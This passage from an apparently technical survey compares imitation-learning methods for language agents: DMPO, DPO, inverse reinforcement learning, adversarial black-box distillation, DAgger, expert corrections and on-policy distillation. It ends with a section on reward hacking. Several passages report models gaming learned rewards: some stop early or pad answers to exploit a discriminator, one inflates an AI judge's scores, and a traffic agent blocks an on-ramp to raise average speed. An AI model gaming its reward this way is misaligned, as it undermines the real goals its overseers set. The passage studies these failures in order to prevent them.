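The only published example suggests that training with DMPO leads to fewer mistakes than training with DPO. Two agents, one trained with each method, were asked to buy green velvet dining chairs for under 200 dollars. Both typed the same search, but only the DMPO agent had first noted the price limit in its reasoning. The DPO agent bought chairs that cost too much and scored 0.33, while the DMPO agent scored 1. Neither agent reversed a choice. The DMPO agent still made an error in its reasoning, describing a price of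 173.99 dollars as slightly over budget.

Llama scored lower on WebShop with noisy pairs (0.666) than with clean ones (0.701), which also fits poorly with the idea that the loss teaches agents to recover from bad states. The noisy losing runs contain the loops that covariate shift is supposed to cause, so they show the learner what to avoid after it has drifted. Perhaps a loop is so easy to distinguish from an expert's run that the learner gains little from the contrast. The two sets of pairs may also have differed in size.

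There is some evidence that DMPO damages a model's general abilities less than DPO does. Shi and colleagues tested the trained agents on MT-Bench, a set of ordinary chat questions with follow-ups. After training on ALFWorld, the DMPO model gave the better follow-up answer in 23.8 percent of cases and the DPO model in 6.2 percent, with the rest tied. DMPO also led after training on the other two tasks, by smaller margins. This is likely because its smaller total weights move the model less far from where it started, which would be a benefit largely unrelated to recovery.

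### Later comparisons

Ma and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison of the two losses, because they trained ETO and DMPO on the same pairs of simulated social conversations. Their method, SDPO, applies DPO to short segments of equal length. Each score in the table is the average of two GPT-4o ratings, one for reaching the agent's goal and one for the relationship between the speakers. The Llama column covers conversations with three partners and the Mistral column with two, so scores are comparable only within a column.

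| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-v0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| BC | 5.16 | 5.32 |
| DPO on a single turn | 5.34 | 5.49 |
| ETO | 5.45 | 5.61 |
| DMPO | 5.43 | 5.63 |
| SDPO | 5.63 | 5.79 |

DMPO and ETO differ by 0.02 on both models, with each method ahead on one. With the data held fixed, DMPO's early-turn weights and length normalisation made no visible difference. SDPO's larger advantage can't be attributed to its loss alone, because it also trains on different pairs, which branch off at the first error.

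In the same experiments, Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama on SDPO's winning conversations alone. The average score was 5.17, almost the same as for BC, so preference training's advantage over BC seems to come more from the contrast with losing conversations than from the extra good examples. They also had GPT-4-turbo, the expert, produce the winning conversations. These were better than the learner's own, but training on them gave a worse agent, with a goal score of 8.11 in conversations with a copy of itself, compared with 8.42. This result casts doubt on Shi and colleagues' choice to use expert transcripts as the winning runs, though it was obtained with SDPO's loss and may not carry over to their method.

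Peng and colleagues did use the learner's own runs on both sides of the preference pairs when they applied DMPO to a 4-billion-parameter command-line agent. They mainly wanted to check that their automatically generated training environments gave reliable scores. After DMPO, the share of tasks the agent solved rose from 4.78 to 6.10 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, about one more task out of 89, and from 21.5 to 23.0 percent on Terminal-Bench Pro. It fell slightly on the original Terminal-Bench, from 14.69 to 14.38 percent. They had no DPO control, so we can't tell from these results what the occupancy constraint contributed.

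Chen and Yuille discuss DMPO in *Agentic-DPO* but use ETO as their whole-run baseline. Their method uses only the states the expert visited. At each state, it samples four actions from the learner, discards any that match the expert's, and treats the most likely of the rest as the losing action, without ever executing it. The table shows the percentage of tasks that Qwen3.5 models of three sizes completed on τ-bench retail, a simulation of customer service in an online shop. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that trains on the learner's own rollouts.

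| Training | 2B | 4B | 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 18.0 | 20.4 | 21.7 |
| ETO | 28.5 | 32.6 | 20.9 |
| GRPO | 32.1 | 35.4 | 40.0 |
| *Agentic-DPO* | 35.2 | 38.5 | 41.4 |

ETO's score for the largest model has a standard deviation of 11.8 points across three seeds, which Chen and Yuille attribute to the high variance of learning from whole runs. Nobody has shown whether DMPO's weights would reduce this variation.

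*Agentic-DPO* nearly doubled BC's score without running the learner on any tasks during training, which makes it harder to attribute improvements over BC to less drift. One part of the method does resemble recovery training. In some transcripts, Chen and Yuille inserted a wrong tool call and an error message, followed by the expert's action and a remark that the previous call had failed. Pomerleau took the same approach with shifted road images. Without these insertions, a 2B model scored only 1.7 points lower on a tool-use test, but 7 points lower when Chen and Yuille also altered the test's wording and layout. They did not repeat this check on τ-bench, where recovery would matter more.

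### Inverse reinforcement learning for text

DMPO keeps the learner close to its BC-trained starting point, whereas inverse reinforcement learning keeps it close to the expert by inferring a reward from the expert's data. Wulfmeier and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of inverse reinforcement learning methods on language models. They trained T5 models with up to 3 billion parameters and a small version of PaLM 2 on summarisation, school maths and translation, all of which call for a single response.

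Their main method was the offline version of IQ-Learn, which adds to the BC loss a penalty linking the values of consecutive states. They also built an online version that uses the learner's own samples. Let $d^B$ be the occupancy measure of those samples and $\alpha$ their share of the mixture. The online version minimises

$$D\big((1-\alpha)\,d^{\pi_\theta}+\alpha\, d^B \,\big\|\, (1-\alpha)\,d^{\pi_E}+\alpha\, d^B\big),$$

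together with a bonus for randomness. Adding the same samples to both sides keeps the divergence finite where the expert has no data. It also extends the penalty to states the learner reached, which the original online IQ-Learn did not do.

The table shows BLEU scores on a test set for English-to-German translation. Without the penalty, the method is ordinary BC. The scores in the last column use the penalty strength that did best on separate development data.

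| Share of learner's samples | No penalty | Best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3 | 34.6 |
| 10 percent | 32.8 | 34.5 |
| 20 percent | 32.3 | 34.5 |

The penalty adds about two points, and the learner's own samples add nothing further, so the improvement did not come from training on states that follow the learner's mistakes. More likely, the penalty limits overfitting. On small samples of a news summarisation dataset, BC's scores rose and then fell during training, while IQ-Learn's did not fall. A bonus for randomness alone could not prevent the decline. Weight decay would have been a useful further control, since it had been enough to bring BC level with ValueDICE on simulated robots.

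Wulfmeier and colleagues also found larger gains on datasets with longer target texts, which they connect to compounding errors. This is a reasonable guess, but the gains may be larger simply because the penalty applies to more text.

To explain why the learner's samples helped so little, the researchers built a toy task in which an agent moves along a row of squares towards a goal, and the environment carries out the wrong move 10 percent of the time. In a version where an agent knocked off the row can return to it, online IQ-Learn beat offline IQ-Learn by more than 11 percent in success rate. In a version where the agent can't return, just as a model that only appends text can't delete what it has written, the two methods were within each other's margin of error.

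GAIL, the adversarial method, worked on the T5 models only after BC training, and Wulfmeier and colleagues found it very hard to stabilise on PaLM 2. A language model can end the task at any point, which makes the discriminator's reward easy to exploit. The model learned to stop immediately if the rewards were negative, and often wrote until it reached the length limit if they were positive, which lowered the quality of its summaries. Adding the BC loss helped control this. Orsini and colleagues had found the same bias towards long episodes in robots, where it was often an advantage.

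The inferred reward may not be much use for judging whether a task succeeded. Its rank correlation was 0.64 with the quality of Reddit post summaries, but only 0.17 with the correctness of maths answers. Most agent benchmarks score the final outcome, as the maths test does.

On the smallest T5 model, an offline IQ-Learn update took only slightly longer than a BC update (196 milliseconds compared with 189). Generating samples for the online version added another 443 milliseconds.

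### Learning from a discriminator when the expert is a black box

Companies that sell access to their strongest models generally return text without the probabilities the models assigned to it. BC needs only the text, and *SODA* (2026) describes it as the standard approach in this setting. But without the expert's probabilities, a training method can't directly calculate how likely the expert would be to produce the learner's own responses. A discriminator can estimate this from samples.

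Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, introduced a method of this kind called Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD). The discriminator starts as a copy of the learner with an extra output that gives each response a single score $D(y)$. Training makes it score the expert's response $y^E$ to a prompt above the learner's response $y^\theta$, by minimising

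$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(D(y^E)-D(y^\theta)\big)\right].$$

Reinforcement learning then trains the learner to raise its own score, and the two networks keep updating together.

For a prompt $x$, the score that minimises the discriminator's loss is

$$D^*(y) = \log\frac{\pi_E(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)} + c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every response to that prompt. Averaged over the learner's responses, this is minus the reverse KL between learner and expert, plus a constant. With an ideal discriminator, each update would therefore reduce the reverse KL over complete responses, which is close to what on-policy distillation does when the expert's probabilities are available.

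Chi and colleagues used GPT-5-Chat as the expert and 200,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. They first gave both networks one pass of warm-up training, using BC for the learner. GPT-4o judged responses to 500 held-out prompts, and the table shows its scores. GPT-5-Chat itself scored 51.7.

| Learner | Before training | BC | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
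| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

GAD beat BC for every learner, by 0.5 to 1.6 points. It also won on three other sets of prompts, where BC often gave little improvement or made the model worse. Human raters preferred GAD's answers more than half the time in almost every comparison and the alternative less than 30 percent of the time. The absolute scores deserve some caution because Chi and colleagues chose which saved version of each model to report partly by its GPT-4o score. A 14-billion-parameter learner also outscored its own expert, which probably reflects an ability to get high scores from the judge more than an ability to do the task.

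The BC-trained learner's responses shared more short phrases with the expert's than the GAD-trained learner's did, yet scored lower. Chi and colleagues take this as a sign that BC copies local wording at the expense of the whole response. In a toy example, they trained a learner that could produce only one cluster of outputs to imitate an expert with several. With BC, the learner spread its outputs over all the expert's clusters. With GAD, it concentrated on a part it could reproduce, as expected from reverse KL.

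The discriminator has to keep training alongside the learner. When Chi and colleagues froze it, the learner began to exploit it after about 300 steps, writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled the expert's. The formula for $D^*$ suggests a reason. The right score depends on the learner's current probabilities, so a frozen discriminator goes out of date as the learner changes. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also emphasises this dependence, and keeps some of the learner's past responses in the discriminator's training to stabilise the reward. Warming up the discriminator also helps. Without this warm-up, the 7B learner's score fell from 50.8 to 49.0, slightly below BC.

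*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) contrasts methods of this kind with preference training on fixed pairs, because their feedback is on the current learner's responses. For an agent, this would be an advantage over DMPO. If training gave the agent a new bad habit, such as rereading the same file, the habit would appear in the discriminator's next batch of rollouts.

But Chi and colleagues tested only single chat responses. Over many turns, an ideal discriminator that read whole transcripts would give no credit for going back after a wrong click the expert would never make, just as the divergences gave none in the shopping example. The learner would also get only one score for the whole run, without learning which of perhaps 80 turns had lowered it.

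The closest test over many steps is *TAD* (2026), which trains robot policies to turn camera images and instructions into movements, using a reward learned from recordings of an expert policy. The reward depends on observed features of the robot rather than a full transcript, so the robot can return to a state it has left. For web agents, Ishmam and Marino also had only the text of a black-box expert. They used no discriminator and asked the expert to rewrite the responses.

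## Expert labels on the learner's own states

An occupancy constraint is meant to teach recovery by changing the loss. The main alternative keeps BC's loss and changes the data. The learner acts, and the expert labels each state the learner reaches with the action the expert would take there. This also avoids the difficulty that arises when states are whole transcripts. The learner never has to return to a history the expert has produced, because the expert supplies an action for whatever history the learner has.

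### DAgger

The original method of this kind is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which Ross and colleagues introduced. It works in rounds:

1. Record the expert doing the task and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Run the current policy and record every state it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action it would take in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data from all earlier rounds and train a new policy on the whole collection.
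5. Repeat from step 2, and finally keep the policy that does best on validation.

The expert can also take some of the turns in step 2, because early policies make many mistakes that later ones will not, and labels for the resulting states are partly wasted. The expert's share of turns must then shrink over the rounds so that its average tends to zero.

In the racing game where BC kept failing several times per lap, the DAgger learner almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never did after 15. Each round added one lap of driving, about 1,000 labelled images. Ross and colleagues also trained a learner to play Super Mario Bros. from a planning program that could see the game's internal state. The planner always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so the BC learner had not learned what to do when it stood right against one, and it often stayed there until time ran out. DAgger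 added those situations to the training data, and the learner stopped getting stuck. The coding agent that kept rereading files was stuck in a similar way, but in the Mario experiment the expert's labels were nearly always right.

The benefit was smaller in a handwriting task, where the learner read a word letter by letter and used each guess to help identify the next. BC got 83.6 percent of letters right and DAgger 85.5 percent. A wrong guess affected only a small part of the next input, so DAgger had fewer follow-on errors to prevent.

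### The linear guarantee

If a learner has error rate $\epsilon$ on its own states, its total cost exceeds the expert's by at most $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost when the expert takes over straight afterwards. The proof compares hybrid runs in which the learner takes the first $t$ turns and the expert takes the rest, from $t=0$ (all expert) to $t=T$ (all learner). Increasing $t$ by one gives the learner one more turn, in a state the learner itself reached. The total cost stays the same if the learner picks the expert's action and rises by at most $u$ otherwise. Adding up the $T$ changes gives the bound.

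DAgger's contribution is to find a policy for which that error rate is low. Each new policy trains on everything collected so far, so as the collection grows, later policies should change less and reach states that resemble those already in it. With enough data per round, and a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, at least one of the policies satisfies

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi_E) + uT\epsilon_N + \text{a constant}.$$

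Here $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest average loss that any single available policy achieves over the states from all $N$ rounds. For 50 turns, $\epsilon_N = 0.01$ and $u = 3$, the main term is 1.5 turns' worth of extra cost. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the task even if the expert takes over afterwards, $u$ can be as large as 50, and the term is 25, the same as BC's bound.

Unlike the error rate in BC's bound, $\epsilon_N$ includes errors in states the learner reaches through its own mistakes, where the right action may be harder to learn. A small model could do well on the expert's states and badly on its own. The theorem also assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks don't have, and many more rounds than anyone runs with a language agent. It explains why the method should help, but it doesn't guarantee how well a particular agent will perform.

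Labelling is also expensive. *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (2026) describes later robotics methods that reduce the labelling needed. SafeDAgger and HG-DAgger selectively query the expert or let it intervene, while DART disturbs the expert's actions and records how the expert recovers. All three still need an environment to act in and an expert to consult.

### Handing the run over to the expert

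When plain DAgger is used to train a language agent, the expert writes an action for every state, but nobody carries out that action while the learner is acting, so the project's tests can't be used to check whether it was good. Lauffer and colleagues therefore have the learner start the task and the expert finish it, taking over at a turn drawn at random from 0 to 30. They call this method on-policy expert corrections. The software rewrites the history in the expert's format but does not tell the expert that another model wrote it.

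They discard runs that fail the tests or contain long repetitions, and they exclude the learner's turns from the loss. The learner's text stays in the input, so the model is trained to predict what the expert did after the learner's history. The yamllint run is one of these corrections.

The table shows how the 32-billion-parameter learner from that run did on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified after further training.

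| Further training data | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2 |
| 3,000 expert transcripts | 36.0 |
| 961 corrected runs and 961 expert transcripts | 39.0 |
| 961 corrected runs and 2,000 expert transcripts | 40.0 |
| Corrected runs, without the mask | 31.8 |
| Corrected runs, without the repetition filter | 36.4 |

The second and fourth rows use almost the same number of transcripts, and the mask leaves the corrected runs with fewer turns to learn from, so the comparison if anything favors BC. But the lead of 4.0 points is only 20 tasks, or between one and two standard errors, depending on how many of the same tasks the two agents solve. Differences in evaluation setup can change a score by almost as much. A model trained on about 5,000 of the same Claude transcripts scored 40.2 percent in its developers' evaluation and 36.4 percent in Lauffer and colleagues' evaluation.

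The mask has a larger effect. Without it, the loss also trains the learner to repeat its own actions, including its mistakes, and nearly the whole gain disappears. Training the same model on its own successful runs made it considerably worse, which also suggests that imitating its own actions is harmful. A 7-billion-parameter learner, however, improved from 13.3 to 17 percent on SWE-bench Lite, a set of easier tasks, with or without the mask.

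If corrections work by reducing covariate shift, they should reduce loops in particular, but GPT-5's classification of the failures doesn't show this. Based on its percentages, the best corrected agent failed about 29 tasks because of loops, no fewer than the agent trained on 3,000 expert transcripts. Most of the extra solved tasks came from a drop in failures that ended in a faulty patch. Perhaps the learner got better at noticing a wrong diagnosis before submitting, which would also be recovery, but better general programming would produce the same result.

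In a second test, Lauffer and colleagues examined whether it matters how long the learner acts before the expert takes over. They split the corrected runs by the turn of the handover and trained agents on equal numbers from each group. Agents scored 31.0 percent with handovers at turns 0 to 6, 32.4 percent at turns 7 to 15, and 32.6 percent at turns 16 to 30. Covariate shift predicts this order, but the highest and lowest scores differ by only eight tasks.

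### Alternating turn by turn

Li and colleagues stay closer to DAgger. At each turn, a weighted coin flip determines whether the expert or the learner acts, and the expert writes a label either way. The learner then trains on all the expert's labels with the ordinary BC loss. They also tried a variant in which the learner takes the first block of turns and the expert takes the rest. This resembles expert corrections, except that the expert also labels the learner's turns.

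The table gives the percentage of tasks solved out of 466 from SWE-bench Verified. GRPO, the reinforcement learning baseline, learned from test results.

| Training | 4B learner | 8B learner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| GRPO | 11.6 | 8.2 |
| BC | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Learner first, then expert | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| Turn-level mixing | 27.3 | 29.8 |

With 466 tasks, a score near 25 percent has a standard error of about 2 points. The difference between two scores has a standard error of 2 to 3 points, depending on how many tasks both methods solve. Mixing's 6.4-point lead over BC for the larger learner is therefore fairly secure. Its other leads over BC and on-policy distillation, between 3.6 and 4.4 points, are suggestive. Mixing came first at both learner sizes, which strengthens the evidence a little, though both sizes faced the same tasks.

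Data volume is a more serious problem for the comparison with BC. The BC learner had only 684 transcripts, all from runs that passed the tests. Mixing used five fresh batches of 512 tasks and dropped only runs without a valid patch, so it may have had over three times as many transcripts. On-policy distillation used the same number of batches as mixing, so it is a fairer comparison in this respect. But distillation started from a model with no agent training, while mixing began with a round of BC, because the expert took every turn in its first batch. A round of BC before distillation might have closed some of the gap.

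Li and colleagues describe the expert's share as decaying towards zero, but in their experiments it went from 1.0 to 0.8 and then stayed at 0.6. DAgger's guarantee doesn't cover a share that stops falling there. The training data also contain almost no long stretches of the learner acting alone. At a share of 0.6, the chance that the learner takes the next ten turns in a row is $0.4^{10}$, about one in 10,000, so a state like the yamllint agent's 29th turn would essentially never occur. If mixing reduces covariate shift, it must do so mainly by teaching the learner to correct a slip within a turn or two. That could be enough to keep slips from growing into long drifts.

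### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation asks less of the expert, which only scores the tokens the learner has written. This takes one pass through the expert and is much cheaper than generating text, but it requires access to the expert's probabilities. Training reduces the divergence between the two models' probabilities in the states the learner reached, most often the reverse KL:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_E(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\right].$$

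*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) presents on-policy distillation as imitation learning with an interactive expert, as in DAgger. The paper reports training T5 models of 77 to 800 million parameters to imitate one with 3 billion. The gains from on-policy distillation were 2.1 times as large as those from standard distillation on summarisation, 1.7 times as large on translation and 1.9 times as large on arithmetic. The best divergence to use as the training loss depended on the task.

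The method became popular because it takes little computation. In *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab started with an 8-billion-parameter model that BC had brought to 60 percent on AIME'24, a maths competition, and raised its score to 70 percent with about 150 steps of on-policy distillation. The lab extrapolated that reaching 70 percent with more BC would have taken 9 to 30 times as much computation, with the higher figure including the computation needed to generate the expert's answers. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra was trained this way on feedback from more than ten specialised experts. These savings concern learning from a good expert in general, and the maths problems had no environment in which the model could drift.

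Li and colleagues compare which states each method trains on, whose actions it reinforces and how it weights them.

| Method | States from | Actions from | Weight on each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC | expert | expert | equal |
| Turn-level mixing | both | expert | equal |
| On-policy distillation | learner | learner | $\log(\pi_E/\pi_\theta)$ |
| Reinforcement learning | learner | learner | how much better than average the outcome was |

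On-policy distillation, in the form shown here, adjusts only actions that the learner already takes. If the learner never runs the tests, the expert cannot score that action favourably, whereas an expert label would introduce it directly. Thinking Machines Lab therefore uses BC first, to make the expert's behaviour possible for the learner, and then distillation to select it. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* names two conditions for success: the two models must reason in compatible ways, and the expert must offer something the learner has not already seen in training, not just a higher benchmark score.

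### How much of an occupancy constraint is left

On whole transcripts, the reverse-KL occupancy constraint is the distillation loss with the weight $W_t$ on each turn. But the two differ in how training follows their slope. Write $\delta_\theta(s)$ for the divergence between the learner's and the expert's action probabilities in state $s$. The gradient of the full constraint is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t W_t\,\nabla_\theta\,\delta_\theta(s_t)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\sum_{k>t} W_k\,\delta_\theta(s_k)\right].$$

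*GR-OPD* (2026) derives the unweighted version and traces the split into two terms to earlier work. The first term makes the learner act more like the expert in the states it has reached. The second makes it avoid actions that lead to later disagreement with the expert.

Standard on-policy distillation drops the second term. Agarwal and colleagues treat the learner's runs as fixed data during each update, because this takes less compute and is more stable. Thinking Machines Lab does the same by setting the discount factor to zero, and found no practical gain from raising it.

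Suppose a shopping agent opens the wrong product with probability 0.1 where the expert would do so with probability 0.01. With equal weights, the penalty for the click is $\log 10$, or 2.3. If the agent's actions on that product's page then add a divergence of 2 from the expert, the full constraint would penalize the click by 4.3. On-policy distillation penalizes the click by 2.3 and separately trains the agent to behave better on the page.

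So on-policy distillation is closer to DAgger than to occupancy matching. It takes the learner's states as given and improves what the learner does there. The missing term changes the final policy only if the learner can't copy the expert perfectly. Leaving it out also has an advantage, because the learner then has no incentive to steer towards histories where both models happen to agree.

### When the expert's advice is poor

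Every method in this section queries the expert on histories that the expert would not have produced. A planner with access to the full state of a game still gives good advice in these cases, but a language model's advice depends on the text in its context, which includes the learner's errors.

Thinking Machines Lab gives an example of a question whose answer depends on ice cubes melting in a frying pan. The learner treats the question as plain arithmetic. The expert, which can solve the problem, penalises the phrases that begin the wrong approach. It doesn't penalise the wrong final answer, because it is entirely predictable from the preceding text. Such feedback teaches the learner to avoid the mistake but not how to recover from it.

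*State-OPD* (2026) finds the same problem in agents. The expert's measured disagreement with the learner fell over a run. When the researchers removed the learner's earlier reasoning from the history and had the expert score the same responses, disagreement rose over the run instead. The earlier reasoning had apparently influenced the expert's scores. This complicates the drift measurements from other distillation papers, in which disagreement grew over the run, because low disagreement late in a run may only reflect that influence.

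The repetition filter in Lauffer and colleagues' experiments may be another symptom. The mask already excludes the learner's own loops from the loss, so repetition can do harm only if it continues after the handover to the expert. With the 7B learner, whose expert was a 32B open model rather than Claude, leaving out the filter cut the score from 17 to 11 percent, below the learner's starting score. The weaker expert seems to have sometimes continued the learner's loops.

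One response is to keep early runs closer to states familiar to the expert. *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* mixes expert and learner turns, using forward KL on the expert's turns and reverse KL on the learner's. The expert's share falls from 1 to 0 over the first 80 percent of training. The table shows results for a 1.7-billion-parameter learner, averaged over ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and WebShop. Unlike the success rate, the score gives partial credit where the benchmark allows it.

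| Expert's share of turns | Score | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain on-policy distillation) | 32.3 | 16.1 |
| 0.25 throughout | 34.4 | 16.1 |
| 0.5 throughout | 35.2 | 15.6 |
| 0.75 throughout | 35.9 | 14.8 |
| From 1 down to 0 | 37.9 | 19.9 |

Fading the expert out raised the success rate by 3.8 points over plain distillation, about two standard errors, and also helped learners of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. Keeping the expert's share constant raised only the score. The researchers think that a learner with constant help picks up the expert's intermediate steps but never practises finishing alone. The differences in success between the constant shares are too small to support this explanation by themselves, but the result raises the question of whether Li and colleagues, who tested no share below 0.6, stopped too early.

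An expert's label can also be wrong for the learner even if the action would work for the expert. DAgger's proof assumes that the expert finishes the task after each mistake, but once deployed, the learner has to continue from the state the expert's action leads to. For example, the expert might start a large rewrite that only it could complete. *Teacher-Student Gaps Are Not Enough* (2026) therefore checks whether the expert's action improves the current learner's final result, and strengthens the training signal on the turns where it does. *Dense Is Not Enough* (2026) also argues against weighting every token equally, because some corrections have little effect later and others are still too hard for the learner.

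### A comparison with the data held equal

Few of these experiments isolate the effect of the training states, because the methods also differ in how much data they use and how they filter it. *LLM4Cov* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. Its agent writes test programs for computer chip designs, runs them in a simulator, and revises them to exercise more of the design. The paper compares two datasets of the same size, made with the same number of simulator runs. The expert repaired its own first drafts in one dataset and the learner's in the other. A learner trained on the repaired learner drafts did better.

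They also found it best to have the expert repair the learner's worst drafts. In a later stage, when the learner had nearly caught up with the expert, the learner's own successful repairs became about as useful as the expert's. They departed from DAgger by training on each stage's data in turn, which worked better than pooling it all.

The final 4-billion-parameter agent passed 69.2 percent of the designs, compared with 63.9 percent for its 30-billion-parameter expert. The benchmark has only 83 designs, so this lead is about one standard error. Most of the improvement came from the first stage, which used only the expert's attempts and raised the agent's pass rate from 28.4 to 60.2 percent. Repairs of the agent's drafts then added 6.8 points, and the agent's own repairs added another 2.2.

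The setting is unusually favourable to recovery because the agent sees only the latest program and the simulator's report on it. Once the agent replaces a bad draft, it no longer sees that draft. The untrained models did at least as well with this short state as with the full history.

### Reinforcement learning on task outcomes

Reinforcement learning also trains on the learner's own states, and it needs no expert. It is attractive for teaching recovery too, because a run in which the agent opens the wrong product, goes back and buys the right one earns the same reward as a run without the detour. By contrast, any divergence between whole transcripts distinguishes the two runs, and an expert's advice helps only if the expert recognises the mistake.

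GRPO has difficulty getting started on hard tasks because it compares several attempts at the same task and gets no signal when they all fail. Li and colleagues' 4B learner began with an 11 percent success rate on SWE-bench Verified. Even if it had an 11 percent chance of success on every training task, all eight attempts would have failed in 39 percent of its groups. GRPO barely improved either learner, but this is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because the training used only 293 tasks and, unlike in many pipelines, did not follow a round of BC. In *Agentic-DPO*'s comparison on simulated customer service, GRPO scored well above BC at every model size.

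A learner trained on outcome rewards can also outperform the models it might have imitated. In *AgentRL* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning completed 91.5 percent of ALFWorld tasks and 56.1 percent of WebShop tasks, while a prompted Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 61.1 and 40.1 percent. In the experiments with a fading share, the expert completed 43.6 percent of the familiar ALFWorld tasks and its best learner 37.1 percent. The test setups differ, but a learner imitating that expert was unlikely to reach 90 percent.

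With a capable expert, distillation takes far less compute than reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab cites results from Qwen3's developers, who brought a model to 67.6 percent on AIME'24 with 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning, and to 74.4 percent with 1,800 GPU hours of on-policy distillation. Where no stronger model exists, the learner can sometimes serve as its own expert. *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which one copy of the learner sees a reference solution or feedback during training and scores the attempts of another copy that doesn't see it.

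The two signals also combine easily, since both use the learner's own runs. Agarwal and colleagues maximise

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[r] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[D(\pi_E\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\big],$$

where $\alpha$ sets the balance between the reward and the distance from the expert, and $D$ can be any of the usual divergences. The second term is an action constraint with the expert as its reference model. The reward can then favour a recovery that the expert would not have thought of, while the expert's token-by-token feedback gives the learner something to work with before it has completed a single task.

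## Occupancy penalties compared with action penalties in reinforcement learning

DMPO and DPO differ in several ways, and both learn from fixed data, so comparing them tells us little about what an occupancy constraint can do while an agent trains in its environment. Laidlaw and colleagues ran a more direct comparison in reinforcement learning. They trained agents on the same tasks with either an occupancy penalty or an action penalty, and tried the same two divergences with each. They wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score on a flawed reward while doing worse at the real goal.

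### When a proxy reward fails

One task simulates a highway where a few self-driving cars mix with human drivers. The real goal is short commutes, but the agent's reward is the average speed of all the cars. In ordinary traffic, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. But the agent learned to stop a car on the on-ramp and leave it there. Cars already on the highway sped up because nobody could merge, while the drivers behind the stopped car waited indefinitely.

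Average speed is a proxy reward, a stand-in for a goal that is hard to specify. Laidlaw and colleagues define a reasonable proxy by how it behaves under a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. The base policy also serves as the reference model for the penalties. Let $R$ be the true reward and $\tilde R$ the proxy. Write $J(\pi, R)$ for a policy's average reward under its occupancy measure, and $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ for the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy's. Subtracting each reward's average under the base policy and dividing by its standard deviation gives the standardised rewards $z$ (true) and $\tilde z$ (proxy). Then $\tilde R$ is an $r$-correlated proxy if, for some $r > 0$,

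$$\sum_{s,a} d^{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}(s,a)\;z(s,a)\,\tilde z(s,a)=r.$$

The correlation between the proxy and the true reward is the ordinary correlation coefficient, calculated over the state-action pairs the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The definition places almost no limit on how far the two rewards can disagree in places the base policy rarely goes. For example, human drivers hardly ever park on an on-ramp, so a proxy can correlate well with the true reward over human driving and still give the wrong reward for parking there.

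### A lower bound on true reward

If a policy stays close enough to the base policy's occupancy measure, a gain in proxy reward guarantees a gain in true reward. Let $g$ be the policy's improvement over the base policy in proxy reward, measured in standard deviations, and let $\chi^2$ be the chi-squared divergence of its occupancy measure from the base policy's. Then

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{base}},R)}{\sigma_R}\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(g-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

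provided the policy never visits a state-action pair that the base policy never visits.

The proof starts by subtracting $r$ times the standardised true reward from the standardised proxy, which leaves a residual with mean zero and variance $1-r^2$ under the base policy. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, changing the occupancy measure can shift the mean of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. So at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$ of the proxy gain can be spurious, and the rest must come from the true reward.

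Suppose the correlation is 0.6 and training raises the proxy by 0.9 standard deviations. If $\chi^2$ is 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.17 standard deviations. If $\chi^2$ is 4, it could fall by as much as 1.17.

The same inequality limits the proxy gain to $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. To guarantee any improvement, a policy must therefore achieve more than 80 percent of the largest proxy gain possible at its distance from the base policy when the correlation is 0.6, and more than 95 percent when it is 0.3. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that in some tasks no policy can meet this requirement, even though policies better than the base exist.

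### Small differences in action, large differences in state

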